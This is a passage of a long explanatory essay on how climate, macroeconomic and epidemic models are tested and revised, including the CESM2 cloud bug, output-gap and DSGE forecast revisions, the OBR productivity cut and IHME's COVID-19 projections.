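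The test showed that something was wrong with the model but didn't identify which equation was at fault. To find out, a team led by scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research put the older cloud formulas back one at a time. They used a coarser grid to save computing time and ran each ice-age simulation for 100 model years, which was too short for the full cooling to develop.

| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling | Sensitivity |
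|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0°C | 6.1°C |
| Entire older atmosphere model | 6.3°C | 3.7°C |
| Older ice-formation scheme only | 5.9°C | 3.8°C |
| Older scheme for droplets, ice and rain only | 6.3°C | 4.3°C |
| Older turbulence scheme only | 8.9°C | 6.2°C |
| Limit on ice crystals removed | 6.9°C | 5.0°C |
| Shorter time step for cloud processes | 8.2°C | 4.8°C |
| Limit removed and shorter time step | 6.4°C | 4.0°C |

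The single swaps interact strongly. Restoring the older ice-formation scheme alone lowers the sensitivity by 2.3°C, and restoring the older scheme for droplets, ice and rain alone lowers it by 1.8°C. Those two effects add up to 4.1°C, but restoring the entire older atmosphere lowers the sensitivity by only 2.4°C. If the older schemes had been restored one after another in a single sequence of runs, whichever of these two came first would have appeared to cause most of the decrease.

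Either swap would have brought the ice-age cooling into the right range, but it would also have removed better physics. The team therefore looked for faults in the new code and found that the developers had added a new ice-formation scheme without updating the limit on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. New ice could add to the total mass of ice but not to the number of crystals, so the crystals became too large and fell out of the clouds too quickly.

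In some places, removing the limit produced about ten times as many crystals as observed. The team brought the number back down by calculating cloud processes every 75 seconds instead of every 600. After minor tuning, the repaired model had a sensitivity of 3.9°C in a standard test that quadruples carbon dioxide, compared with 5.3°C for the released version. Much of the excess sensitivity therefore came from the limit, which was in effect a bug, and from a time step that was too long.

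Ice-age temperatures had been part of the evidence against the released version, but they were no longer an independent test of the repaired one, because the team had chosen the repairs partly for their effect on those temperatures. The repaired model's pattern of cloud cover matched one set of satellite observations better than before (the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.90), but its pattern of sunlight reflected by clouds matched satellite data slightly worse (the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.85).

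Recorded warming could hardly distinguish the two versions. Both simulate the observed rise of about 1.1°C since 1850, because the repaired model has less warming from greenhouse gases and also less cooling from aerosols. The difference in sensitivity also takes time to appear. Estimates from only the first 20 years after carbon dioxide quadruples are 3.4°C for the released model and 3.2°C for the repaired one.

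### Combining the evidence

None of these tests can determine climate sensitivity alone, but together they can narrow it considerably. As an invented example, suppose a scientist initially considers 3°C and 5°C equally likely. Studies of cloud processes favour 3°C by two to one, recorded warming favours it by two to one, and evidence from the ice age favours it by three to one. If the three lines of evidence have independent errors, the odds multiply to 12 to 1 for 3°C. But if the first two depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth only two to one together, and the combined odds fall to 6 to 1.

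A large review led by Steven Sherwood in 2020 combined evidence from physical processes, recorded warming and past climates. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports the review's result as a 66% chance that sensitivity is between 2.6°C and 4.1°C, and a 90% chance that it is between 2.2°C and 4.9°C. The range narrowed even though the spread of the newest models had widened.

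In 2021 the IPCC put its best estimate of climate sensitivity at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C. For its temperature projections, it weighted the models by how well they matched past warming, rather than simply averaging them as it had before, and combined the result with a simpler model tuned to the new sensitivity estimate. Depending on the emissions scenario, this gave 0.2–0.7°C less warming by 2100 than the simple average.

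Researchers who study floods or crop failures couldn't simply adopt those projections, because they covered only global temperature and sea level. Many kept averaging all the models, although 18% of the new ones had sensitivities above 5°C. Hausfather and colleagues called this the "hot model" problem. They suggested leaving out models with a transient response outside 1.4–2.2°C, which removes about 40% of them. A stricter rule, which keeps only sensitivities of 2.5–4°C, removes about 60%.

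They did not want researchers to discard the hot models, which remain useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. A model with too high a sensitivity may also simulate rainfall or drought well. Researchers can still use it to study what happens at 2°C of global warming instead of what happens in 2100. They take each model's results from the years when it reaches 2°C and use a separate estimate of when that warming will occur, so the model's other results remain useful even if it warms at the wrong speed.

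### Evidence that points the other way

So far the tests have mostly counted against high sensitivities. One change in method had the opposite effect. Analysts can estimate sensitivity from the temperature record without a full climate model:

λ = (ΔF − ΔN) / ΔT

sensitivity = 4 / λ

ΔT is the warming so far and ΔF is the heating that caused it. ΔN is the part of this heating that the planet has not yet balanced by emitting more heat. Most of it goes into the oceans. The result, λ, is the extra energy the planet loses for each degree of warming. With the illustrative values ΔT = 1.0, ΔF = 2.4 and ΔN = 0.6, λ is 1.8 and the sensitivity is 2.2°C.

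This calculation assumes λ will stay the same, but λ depends on where the warming happens, which is called the *pattern effect*. In recent decades the western tropical Pacific has warmed more than the eastern Pacific and much of the Southern Ocean. Warmth in the west spreads through the upper air and helps low clouds form over the cooler waters in the east, where they reflect sunlight. If the cooler regions catch up later, some of those clouds will disappear. If λ falls to 1.3 as a result, the same measurements imply a sensitivity of 3.1°C instead of 2.2°C.

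The increase of 0.9°C in this example comes entirely from the change in structure. But analysts estimate the future change in λ largely from climate models, so the temperature record is no longer a fully independent check on those models. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that this kind of calculation constrains the upper end of the range fairly little, partly because of the pattern effect and partly because nobody knows exactly how much aerosols have cooled the climate.

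The pattern effect also weakens the case against the hot models. If an unusual pattern of sea temperatures has slowed warming since 1980, a model could simulate too much warming over that period and still have the right sensitivity. Tokarska and colleagues estimated that natural variation in the Pacific had lowered the warming trend by only about 0.02°C per decade, compared with an observed trend of 0.19°C per decade. An adjustment that small would not bring many models into line with observations. But their estimate covers only natural variation, and the pattern may have other causes that the models fail to simulate.

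A physical argument also supports high sensitivity. Melting cloud ice slows warming only while there is ice left to melt. ICCI's *Potential Climate Sensitivity Above 5°C from Cloud Feedback Mechanisms* describes research in which this effect disappears as clouds become mostly liquid. If that is right, sensitivity rises as the planet warms, and the ice age climate may be a poor guide to a much hotter one.

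In 2022 Nicholas Lewis, an independent climate researcher, reanalysed the evidence in the Sherwood review with a different statistical method and several different inputs. His central estimate was much lower, a little above 2°C, but he had changed both the structure and the data. Sherwood and Chris Forest argued in 2024 that the ranges from the earlier assessments were still about right. They thought later studies that claimed narrower ranges had left out important structural uncertainties, such as missing processes.

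More recent satellite evidence counts against very low sensitivities. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared models with measurements from 2001 to 2023 of the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it emits. The imbalance grew over that period, and models with low sensitivities, especially below 2.5°C, could not reproduce the observed trends in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat. The record is short, and falling aerosol pollution also affects it, so this is better evidence against the bottom of the range than for any particular value.

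### Why agreement between models can be weak evidence

When ten new models all give high sensitivities, they may not be ten independent pieces of evidence. *Equilibrium Climate Change*, a chapter by Mitchell, Manabe and colleagues in the IPCC's 1990 report, reviewed more than 20 simulations, most of which gave between 3.5°C and 4.5°C. They suspected that many of the results clustered around 4°C because the models left out changes in the make-up of clouds, which the Met Office had just added to its model. They warned that a result common to most models might only reflect a shared and possibly mistaken way of representing the atmosphere.

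Reto Knutti and colleagues later drew up a family tree of climate models by measuring how similar their simulated climates were. Models from the same centre or with shared code tended to group together, and new versions often resembled their predecessors. Teams reuse code because writing a climate model from scratch takes years, but any errors in that code can carry over into the new model.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of n models all have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent models:

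n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty-seven models with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent models. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The true correlation between climate models is unknown and varies from pair to pair, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

Liang, Gillett and Monahan (2020), in *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming*, tested a method that weights simulations by how realistic and how independent they are. Such weights remove some of the double counting, but only evidence from outside the models can reveal an error that every model shares.

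### Which evidence could reject a new structure, and how soon

The ice age was a strong test of CESM2 because the developers had not tuned the model to it and conditions were different enough from today's for a faulty cloud feedback to produce an error of several degrees. The twentieth-century record was a weaker test because the developers had tuned the model to it and a faulty cloud feedback would produce a smaller error. Recorded warming since 1980 was a better test than the full century because aerosol cooling had been roughly steady, although the pattern effect leaves some doubt about it.

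Testing the new models went quickly. The developers of CESM2 and several other models reported high sensitivities in 2019. Tokarska and colleagues published their comparison with recorded warming in March 2020, the ice-age result for CESM2 followed in February 2021, and the repaired version came out in 2022. It therefore took about two years to show that the new structure was probably wrong and another year to find out why.

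But this speed depended on decades of earlier work by other scientists, who had collected temperature records and reconstructed the ice age, so the modellers did not have to wait for the climate to change. Estimates of the sensitivity itself narrowed far more slowly. A US National Academy of Sciences report gave a range of 1.5–4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC still considered that range likely in its fifth report, more than thirty years later. The lower end rose to 2.5°C only in 2021.

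## Economic forecasts and telling revised data from revised models

Economists can test their forecasts much sooner than climate scientists can, because new GDP figures come out every quarter. But statistical offices keep correcting those figures for years. If economists now think the economy was stronger in 1975 than they thought at the time, they may have corrected figures for 1975, data from later years, or a changed model.

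Estimates of the output gap, the difference between actual and potential GDP, can change for all of these reasons. Central banks use the gap when they set interest rates, because output above potential tends to push inflation up, while output below it means workers and factories are idle. Economists often estimate potential output as the trend in actual output. *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) tested eight ways of estimating this trend on US data for 1966–1997.

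### Separating corrected figures from hindsight

For every quarter and every method, they compared three estimates of the gap:

- The *real-time* estimate uses only the figures available in that quarter. For early 1975, it fits a trend to the data as they stood in early 1975 and takes the gap at the end of the series.
- The *quasi-real* estimate uses the corrected figures published in 2000 but still stops in early 1975.
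- The *final* estimate uses the corrected figures for the whole period, including all the later quarters.

The difference between the real-time and quasi-real estimates comes only from data corrections. The difference between the quasi-real and final estimates comes only from later observations, which change the trend. The typical sizes (root mean squares) for the four simplest methods, in percentage points of output, were:

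| Method | Total revision | Corrected data | Later observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend | 5.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Curved (quadratic) trend | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Smoothed trend (Hodrick–Prescott filter) | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Later observations mattered more in every row, though the two parts don't add up to the total because root mean squares are not additive. For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was also larger than the standard deviation of the final gap. Depending on the method, the real-time and final estimates had opposite signs in 22% to 49% of quarters. With the straight-line trend, the real-time estimate showed a severe slump at the low point of the 1975 recession, but the final estimate put output roughly at its potential.

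Later observations matter so much because the trend at the end of a series is hard to estimate without them. Suppose that output has grown by 3% a year and then grows by only 1%. If the trend is still 3%, output is now about 2% below potential, but if the trend has slowed to 1%, output is still at potential. That year's figures fit both explanations, and only data from later years can show which is right.

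The other four methods are statistical models with several parameters, so Orphanides and van Norden could divide the effect of later observations further. They made a fourth estimate, which takes its parameters from the whole period but otherwise uses only data up to the quarter in question. Averages, unlike root mean squares, do add up:

| Model | Average revision | Corrected data | Re-estimated parameters | Other hindsight |
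|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant trend growth (Watson) | 2.53 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 0.71 |
| Same, with inflation (Kuttner) | 3.57 | 0.74 | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| Drifting trend growth (Harvey–Clark) | 1.17 | 0.27 | −0.05 | 0.96 |
| Same, with inflation (Gerlach–Smets) | 1.64 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

In Watson's model, data corrections account for 15% of the average revision, re-estimated parameters for 57% and other hindsight for 28%. Revisions in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so they measure how far the real-time estimates were too low overall and not how much they varied.

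Except for the trend with a break, none of this is structural revision in the strict sense, because the equations stayed the same and a fixed procedure re-estimated the parameters. Orphanides and van Norden assumed that economists would have added the break in 1977, so the revision for the few years before then includes a change of structure.

Watson's and Kuttner's models treat trend growth as a constant. US growth slowed over the period, so re-estimation kept lowering the supposed constant. Each change counts as a data revision, but if a parameter that should be fixed keeps moving in the same direction, the equation is probably wrong. The Harvey–Clark model lets trend growth drift, and re-estimating its parameters made little difference.

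The standard errors from the models with constant growth were also too small. In Kuttner's model the typical revision was 3.98 points, three times the 1.32 that the standard errors implied. In the Harvey–Clark model it was 1.82 points, close to the implied 1.75. Adding inflation made the typical revision larger in both pairs of models, even though inflation responds to the gap and so should help to estimate it. The inflation equation had its own parameters to estimate, and errors in these outweighed the benefit of the extra information.

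Later work has found much the same. *The Reliability of Real Time Estimates of the Euro Area Output Gap* finds that unstable parameters caused most of the uncertainty in estimates from 1999 to 2006 and data corrections caused little, although corrections mattered more in the United States. According to *The Federal Reserve's output gap*, the Fed's real-time estimates no longer have the downward bias they had in the 1980s, but revisions to them are still as large as the gap itself.

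### What credit markets added to forecasts in 2008

The output-gap study kept the equations fixed while the data changed, whereas the 2008 recession allows a comparison between two sets of equations. Many central banks forecast with *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models, which contain equations for how households spend and work, how firms invest and set prices, and how the central bank sets interest rates. Decisions in the model depend on expectations about the future, and random shocks keep disturbing the economy. To make a forecast, economists estimate the parameters from past data, work out which shocks best explain recent events, and calculate how the effects of those shocks will fade or spread.

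A standard version, published by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters in 2007, has no banks that can run into trouble. The extended version adds *financial frictions*, which make borrowing more expensive when lenders fear default. Its central equation describes the *credit spread*, the extra return that lenders require above the safe interest rate:

spread = b + ζ · (q + k − n) + σ

Here q is the price of firms' capital, k is the amount of capital and n is the owners' own money in the business, all measured as percentage deviations from normal. The term in brackets therefore measures how heavily firms depend on borrowing. The shock σ represents changes in how risky borrowers are, and b is a more general risk premium. If ζ and σ are both zero, the equation reduces to the one in the standard model.

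The new equation creates a feedback loop. Suppose a firm has capital worth 100 and debts of 50, so its owners' stake is 50. If the capital loses 10% of its value, the stake falls by 20%, to 40. Lending to the firm is now riskier, so lenders charge it more interest, and it invests less. When many firms invest less, the price of capital falls further.

Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012), in *DSGE Model Based Forecasting*, ran both versions using only the data available at the time. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed on 15 September 2008. In January 2009 the latest GDP figures still covered only the period up to September, but interest rates and credit spreads for the final quarter were already known. The models gave these forecasts for growth in that final quarter, not annualized:

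| Model and data | Growth |
|---|---|
| Standard model, data to September | +0.5% |
| Model with financial frictions, data to September | 0.0% |
| Same, with interest rates and spreads to December | −1.3% |
| Actual growth | −1.7% |

The new structure lowered the forecast by 0.5 points, and three more months of financial data lowered it by another 1.3. Lehman failed so late in the third quarter that it hardly affected the average spread for that quarter, which is why the extended model did not forecast the slump from the September data. With the December data, its forecast matched the average of the professional forecasters in the Blue Chip survey, who had seen the news. In a blog post about these results, Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide described the standard model's forecast as out of touch with reality.

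The 1.3-point improvement depended on the model's structure and the data together. Credit spreads were an existing measurement that anyone could look up in 2008, but the standard model didn't use them. The new equation made them informative about GDP. A full comparison would also need the standard model's forecast with the December figures, which is missing here, because that model could at least have used the interest rate.

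The revision also changed parts of the model unrelated to banks. In *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2014) compared estimates of how rigid prices are, on a scale where 0 means that firms reset their prices freely every quarter. The estimate was 0.65 in Smets and Wouters's work and 0.87 in the model with financial frictions. Adding credit spreads to the standard model as data, without the new equations, raised it to 0.81. Much of the increase therefore came from the data, even though it was part of a structural revision.

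This parameter matters for the inflation forecast. Del Negro and colleagues estimated the extended model from data for 1964 to September 2008, added the interest rate and credit spread for the last quarter of that year, and forecast the next four years. The model predicted a sharp fall in output and a slow recovery, and its forecast of output for late 2012 was very close to the actual level. It also predicted that inflation would stay at around 1%. Several economists had argued that models of this type must be wrong, because they seemed to predict falling prices in a recession as deep as 2008's, and prices kept rising. When prices are rigid, firms that can change them look further ahead, and in this model they expected costs to recover.

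The forecast was wrong about firms' costs, which fell much further than predicted. These runs also used figures as corrected by 2012, although forecasts from the original figures had been very similar.

The new structure did not predict the crisis either. The late-2008 slump was outside the 90% range of both versions' October 2007 forecasts. In July 2008 the extended model forecast roughly zero growth for the final quarter and gave a much higher chance of a severe fall, so the actual figure was almost inside its 90% range. Over the whole period from 1992 to 2011, the standard model was more accurate on average. The extra mechanism improved forecasts when credit markets were in distress and made them somewhat worse in normal times.

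### Did the modellers choose the mechanism with hindsight?

By 2012 economists knew that a credit crisis had caused the recession, so it isn't surprising that a model with a credit mechanism fitted it better. Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide point out that all the components of their model were public before 2008. Economists had described the main mechanism in 1999. But many other mechanisms were public too, and a forecaster in 2007 would have had to pick this one. The New York Fed didn't add this mechanism to its own DSGE model, which is separate from its Staff Nowcast, until 2010.

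Forecasts made after that date are a fairer test, because nobody could have chosen the mechanism to fit years that hadn't happened yet. *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Cai, Del Negro and colleagues, 2018) examines the forecasts that the New York Fed produced with the model from 2011 to 2016. The model's errors for GDP growth were about the same as those of the Blue Chip survey, and at horizons of two years or more they were clearly smaller than those of the Federal Reserve's policymakers. In early 2011 the policymakers projected a fairly quick recovery, with growth above 4%, while the model correctly forecast a slow one. The policymakers' inflation forecasts were better than the model's up to two years ahead.

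The researchers then ran the standard model on the data available at each date in the same period, and its growth forecasts were much worse. It explained the recession mainly by shocks with short-lived effects, so it predicted a rapid rebound. When the rebound didn't come, the model's estimates included more temporary shocks, each followed by a predicted rebound, and its growth forecasts rose further. In the extended model, a shock to the risk premium reduces growth for almost three years, so that model predicted a long period of weak growth.

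A model that always predicts slow recoveries would also have done well after 2011. To check whether the extended model had this bias, Cai and colleagues ran it on data from April 1982, at the bottom of an earlier recession. It correctly predicted a fast recovery because it attributed that recession largely to high interest rates and other shocks that fade quickly.

This is good evidence that the mechanism describes something real, but weaker evidence that modellers could have known to include it before 2008. The roughly 20 forecasts from 2011 to 2016 all concern a single recovery, so they amount to far fewer than 20 independent tests. The growth forecasts also started from the New York Fed staff's estimate of the current quarter, although that mainly affects the first quarter of each forecast.

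### Forecasting while the structure is in doubt

Equations that used to work can stop working when the economy changes. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this is likely whenever policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour in response. His argument is known as the *Lucas critique*. For example, firms that trust the central bank to control inflation may raise prices less during a boom than they otherwise would. If the bank stops trying to control inflation, the old link between booms and prices will no longer hold.

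DSGE models are partly an answer to Lucas, since they describe how people's plans depend on policy, but their equations still need to contain the right policy. From 2009, US interest rates were close to zero and the Federal Reserve was promising to keep them there. To analyse those years, Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide replaced the usual rule for setting interest rates with a period of zero rates lasting as long as markets then expected. They changed only one of the model's basic equations, but the solution changed for every variable because people's plans depend on future interest rates.

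Forecasters often notice that something has shifted before they know what it is. One remedy is an *intercept correction*, which adds the model's recent errors to its next forecast. If a model predicted 2% growth and the result was 0.5%, the forecaster lowers the next forecast by 1.5 percentage points. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry explained that this crude adjustment often works because many of the worst forecasting failures follow a sudden shift in the average level of a series. The correction removes most of the resulting error even when the cause of the shift is unknown.

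The correction also has a cost, because the latest error is partly noise. Suppose that a model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of s, and that the average level then shifts by d. The expected squared errors are

without correction: d² + s²

with correction: 2s²

The correction therefore helps if the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. With a noise standard deviation of s = 0.5 and a shift of d = 1.5, it reduces the expected squared error from 2.5 to 0.5. If nothing has shifted, it doubles the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.5. Averaging the last four errors reduces the noise, but it works properly only if all four came after the shift.

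After a few quarters in which predicted rebounds didn't happen, an intercept correction would probably have improved the standard model's forecasts in 2011. But it would not have explained why growth was weak or shown when the weakness would end. A correction also can't distinguish a lasting change from a strike or a cold winter, so the forecaster still has to judge whether the recent errors will continue. In a published revision, the correction belongs in a separate entry, like other parameters that rest on judgement.

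Forecasters who have two plausible structures can also combine them. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016), in *Dynamic prediction pools*, did this for the DSGE models with and without financial frictions. In a prediction pool, the combined probability of each outcome is a weighted average:

p = w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂

In a *dynamic* pool, the weight w changes with the models' recent performance. In a simplified version, suppose the model with frictions has a weight of 30% and the standard model 70%. GDP then falls sharply, an outcome that the model with frictions had given a probability of 20% and the standard model 5%. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.060 and 0.035, so the new weight of the model with frictions is 0.060 / 0.095, or 63%. To keep either model's weight from getting stuck near 100%, the forecaster can move the weights part of the way back towards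 50% before each new forecast.

For 1992–2011, Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide found strong evidence that the best weights changed over time. The model with frictions deserved more weight during financial distress and less in calm periods. This result is more useful than the average over the whole period, which would have led a forecaster to discard the model that worked best in the crisis.

Pools react late, though, because a model has to forecast better before it gains weight. With equal weights, the January 2009 forecasts of +0.5% and −1.3% would have averaged −0.4%, still far above the actual figure. Pools also need regular results to score forecasts against and at least one model with the relevant mechanism. The New York Fed had no such model in 2007.

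### Britain's lower productivity forecast

In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) lowered its long-standing assumption about trend productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, even though the latest figures were fairly good. The OBR produces the official forecasts behind the UK government's budgets. Its growth forecast depends heavily on trend productivity growth, the rate at which output per hour would grow without temporary ups and downs. Moore reports in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* that the new rate is 0.7% in 2026, rising gradually to 1.0% in 2030. The OBR also cut its forecast for GDP growth in 2026 from 1.9% to 1.4%.

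A difference of 0.3 points leaves output about 1.5% lower after five years. Lower output reduces tax revenue, and the OBR estimated that the change on its own could have lowered government revenue by about £16 billion in 2029–30, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025). The actual change in expected revenue was different because the OBR also revised other parts of its forecast and the government raised taxes.

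New data alone could not have caused the cut, because the latest figures pointed the other way. *Autumn Budget 2025* (Partington, 2025) reports that the OBR raised its growth forecast for 2025 from 1% to 1.5%. Statisticians had revised growth in late 2024 upwards, and the first quarter of 2025 had been stronger than expected. A month before the budget, *Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025) noted that recent news on productivity was, if anything, good, and that the OBR had not changed its view of the trend significantly for eight years.

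The OBR said the rebounds it had expected after the pandemic and the energy price crisis had "not materialised". It said the new figure reflected British productivity in its historical and international context, not any particular government policy. The cut rested on years of disappointing figures that the OBR had previously treated as temporary and now judged to be permanent. Economists also have to decide whether weakness is temporary or permanent when they estimate an output gap, and the standard DSGE model wrongly treated it as temporary when it kept predicting a rebound after 2008.

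The cut is better described as a parameter change based mainly on judgement than as a structural revision, because the OBR changed the value of a trend and the sources describe no new equation. On the same day, the OBR published a separate paper, *Forecasting productivity*, which sets out the reasoning and some alternative scenarios, so readers who disagree with the judgement can see what a different trend would imply.

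The OBR's March 2026 *Economic and fiscal outlook* kept the lower forecast and was little changed from November, with GDP growth still averaging about 1.5%. This barely tested the forecast, because a few months of data contain almost no information about a trend. If annual productivity growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point, its average over n years has a standard error of 1/√n points. A difference of 0.3 points would then take about 44 years to reach two standard errors.

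The OBR will therefore have to keep setting this number largely by judgement. More frequent reviews could have spread the £16 billion over several budgets, but they would not make the trend easier to measure.

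## Epidemic projections and recognising that a model's form has failed

Epidemic modellers get new figures every day, so they can discover a wrong equation within weeks, whereas the OBR may need decades to find out whether its productivity trend is right. In spring 2020 the White House often cited a forecast of US COVID-19 deaths that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington produced. In late April IHME expected about 72,000 deaths by 4 August. On 4 May it changed its model, and the forecast rose to about 134,000.

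### A fitted curve and a compartment model

Many epidemiologists forecast with *compartment models*, which divide the population into groups and calculate how many people move between them each day. An SEIR model has four groups: people who are susceptible (S), exposed but not yet infectious (E), infectious (I), and recovered or dead (R). In a population of N people, the equations are

dS/dt = −βSI/N

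dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person infects others when everyone is susceptible. People spend an average of 1/σ days exposed and 1/γ days infectious, so at the start of an epidemic each infectious person infects β/γ others. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, that is 2.5 people. If distancing removes 70% of contacts, the number falls to 0.75 and the epidemic shrinks. If half of the lost contacts then return, it rises to 1.6 and the epidemic grows again.

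IHME's first model, released on 26 March 2020, had no such groups. It fitted a curve to reported deaths. Most SEIR models of the time projected millions of deaths in the United States and Europe, and *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains that IHME's researchers wanted an alternative because those models didn't account for how people and governments would react. The technical description of the fitted curve, *Appendix B* (2020), gives an equation equivalent to

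daily deaths = (Lα/√π) · exp(−α²(t − m)²)

L is the eventual total, m is the day of the peak, and α sets how steep the curve is. The timing of the peak depended on when governments ordered people to keep their distance.

Because t − m is squared, the curve is symmetric about its peak, so predicted deaths fall as fast as they rose. If daily deaths rise from 100 to a peak of 800 in 20 days, the equation predicts that they will return to 100 in another 20 days, for a total of about 19,700 deaths. If the decline actually takes twice as long as the rise, the total is about 29,500. Data from before the peak can't show which will happen, so the forecast of the decline comes from the choice of equation.

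The modellers chose this rigidity because it kept the forecasts stable when data were scarce. Aravkin (2020), one of the modellers, explains that they originally wanted to estimate when hospitals would be busiest. A symmetric curve is less of a problem for that purpose, because the date of the peak doesn't depend on how quickly deaths fall afterwards. The symmetry matters much more for the total number of deaths, the figure that made the news.

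In April, IHME made the curve more flexible by adding 13 copies of the fitted bell, with peaks two days apart and a separate weight for each. The sum can have a flat top or lean to one side. But the last copy peaks only 12 days after the original and all the copies have the same width, so the sum soon falls at least as steeply as the last bell.

### Intervals that were too narrow, then wide enough

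In *Learning as We Go* (2020), Marchant, Samia and colleagues checked IHME's forecasts for US states against the deaths reported the next day. A 95% interval should contain the outcome in about 95% of locations.

| Forecast for | Inside the interval | Fewer deaths than the interval | More deaths than the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
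| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 April | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 2 May (revised model) | 45% | 47% | 8% |

At first IHME calculated the intervals from how closely the data determined the curve's parameters, which assumes that the curve has the right shape. From 5 April it refitted the model to shorter stretches of past data, measured how far each fit missed the later deaths, and based the intervals on those errors. Marchant and colleagues found that the central forecasts had not improved, so the better coverage probably came from the new intervals being much wider. The new method could measure only errors that had already happened, and in early April few places were far past their peaks.

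Intervals can fail even if the epidemic curve has the right shape. Most of the misses were too high on Monday 30 March and too low on the Tuesday, possibly because offices that are closed at weekends often report deaths late. Other models were also inaccurate. *A Case Study in Model Failure* (2020) compared four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York State from 25 March to 5 June and found that only 10.2% of the predictions were within 10% of the actual count.

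On 14 April, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) criticised the curve more specifically in *Caution Warranted*. They objected that the model had no epidemiological basis and compared it to *Farr's law*, an old method that assumes epidemics follow a bell curve. Many bell curves fit the early data about equally well but give very different totals, and a single bell curve can't fit a second wave after restrictions end. The model also had few complete epidemics to draw on. The most complete was in China's Hubei province, which had much stricter measures than most other places.

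Jewell and colleagues pointed out that the intervals did not allow for the model itself being wrong. The central forecast for New York had already risen from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 in three days. They thought the model might be reliable only for short-term projections.

### What changed on 4 May

The new model was a hybrid that still fitted a curve to deaths, but then passed the results to an SEIR model in which transmission depended on people's movements, testing, temperature and population density. It forecast 134,475 deaths by 4 August, with a range of 95,092 to 242,890, according to IHME (2020). The old model's last forecast was 72,433, with a range of 59,343 to 114,228, according to International Business Times' *US Coronavirus Death Toll Estimate Surges To 72,433*. The new central forecast was well above the top of the old range, and reported US deaths also exceeded that range, passing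 150,000 before the end of July.

IHME gave several reasons for the increase. Its director, Christopher Murray, told Fox News that the main driver was mobile phone data showing that people were moving around more (Halon, *IHME director explains big spike in COVID death projections*, 2020). His colleague Emmanuela Gakidou said that IHME had assumed every state would keep strict distancing until at least the end of May, which was no longer true. She added, in IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020), that peaks were proving flatter and longer than expected. IHME's notes on the release, reproduced in WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington’s Institute* (2020), attribute the increase to the "combined effects" of these changes without dividing it between them.

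In a two-by-two table of old and new models and data, most of the effect of mobility would count as an interaction between model and data. The old model had used mobility data since 17 April, but only to weight each kind of distancing order, so its forecast would hardly change if people moved around more while the orders stayed in place.

The European forecasts in the same release allow a rough estimate of how much new death figures and changes to the fitted curve raised the US forecast, because IHME had not yet applied the hybrid model to Europe. The combined forecast for the UK, Italy, France, Spain and Germany rose by 22%, from about 112,000 deaths to 137,000, while the US forecast rose by 86%. If the new figures and curve changes had also added 22% in the United States, they would account for about 16,000 of the 62,000 extra deaths, leaving about 46,000 for the SEIR stage and its mobility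 data. But the European increases varied from 10% in Spain to 50% in the UK, and applying those percentages to the United States would attribute between 7,000 and 36,000 of the extra deaths to the new figures and curve changes.

The US states also differed, according to CNN's *Key coronavirus model doubles projected US deaths to 134,000* (2020). New York's forecast rose by 7,800 deaths, or about a third, and longer peaks partly explain increases like this one. Georgia was reopening, and mobility there had been rising since early April. Its forecast grew to about two and a half times its earlier level. Longer peaks and rising mobility therefore both seem to have mattered, in proportions that varied by state.

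IHME could have measured the effect of mobility by running the hybrid model with mobility held at its April level. Once the hybrid was in use, new data had a much smaller effect on the forecast, adding 7% over sixteen days of updates. The forecast rose to 137,184 on 10 May, mainly because of mobility, according to IHME's *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up* (2020), and to 143,357 on 20 May.

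The revised model's first daily forecasts were poor. Reported deaths fell inside the model's interval in only 45% of locations on 2 May and 23% on 4 May, mostly because the model predicted too many deaths. Those days were a Saturday and a Monday, so late reporting may again partly explain the errors. IHME replaced the fitted-curve stage on 29 May, less than four weeks after introducing the hybrid.

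That third version did reasonably well. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared forecasts made in July with deaths up to 12 weeks later. The typical error was 23.7% for IHME and 24.6% across all the models, although IHME's own staff made the comparison. They also noted that SEIR models tend to overestimate deaths, because people become more careful and governments impose restrictions when an epidemic gets worse. So IHME's original worry about these models was reasonable, even though its bell curve was a poor solution.

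### Ebola and the shape of early growth

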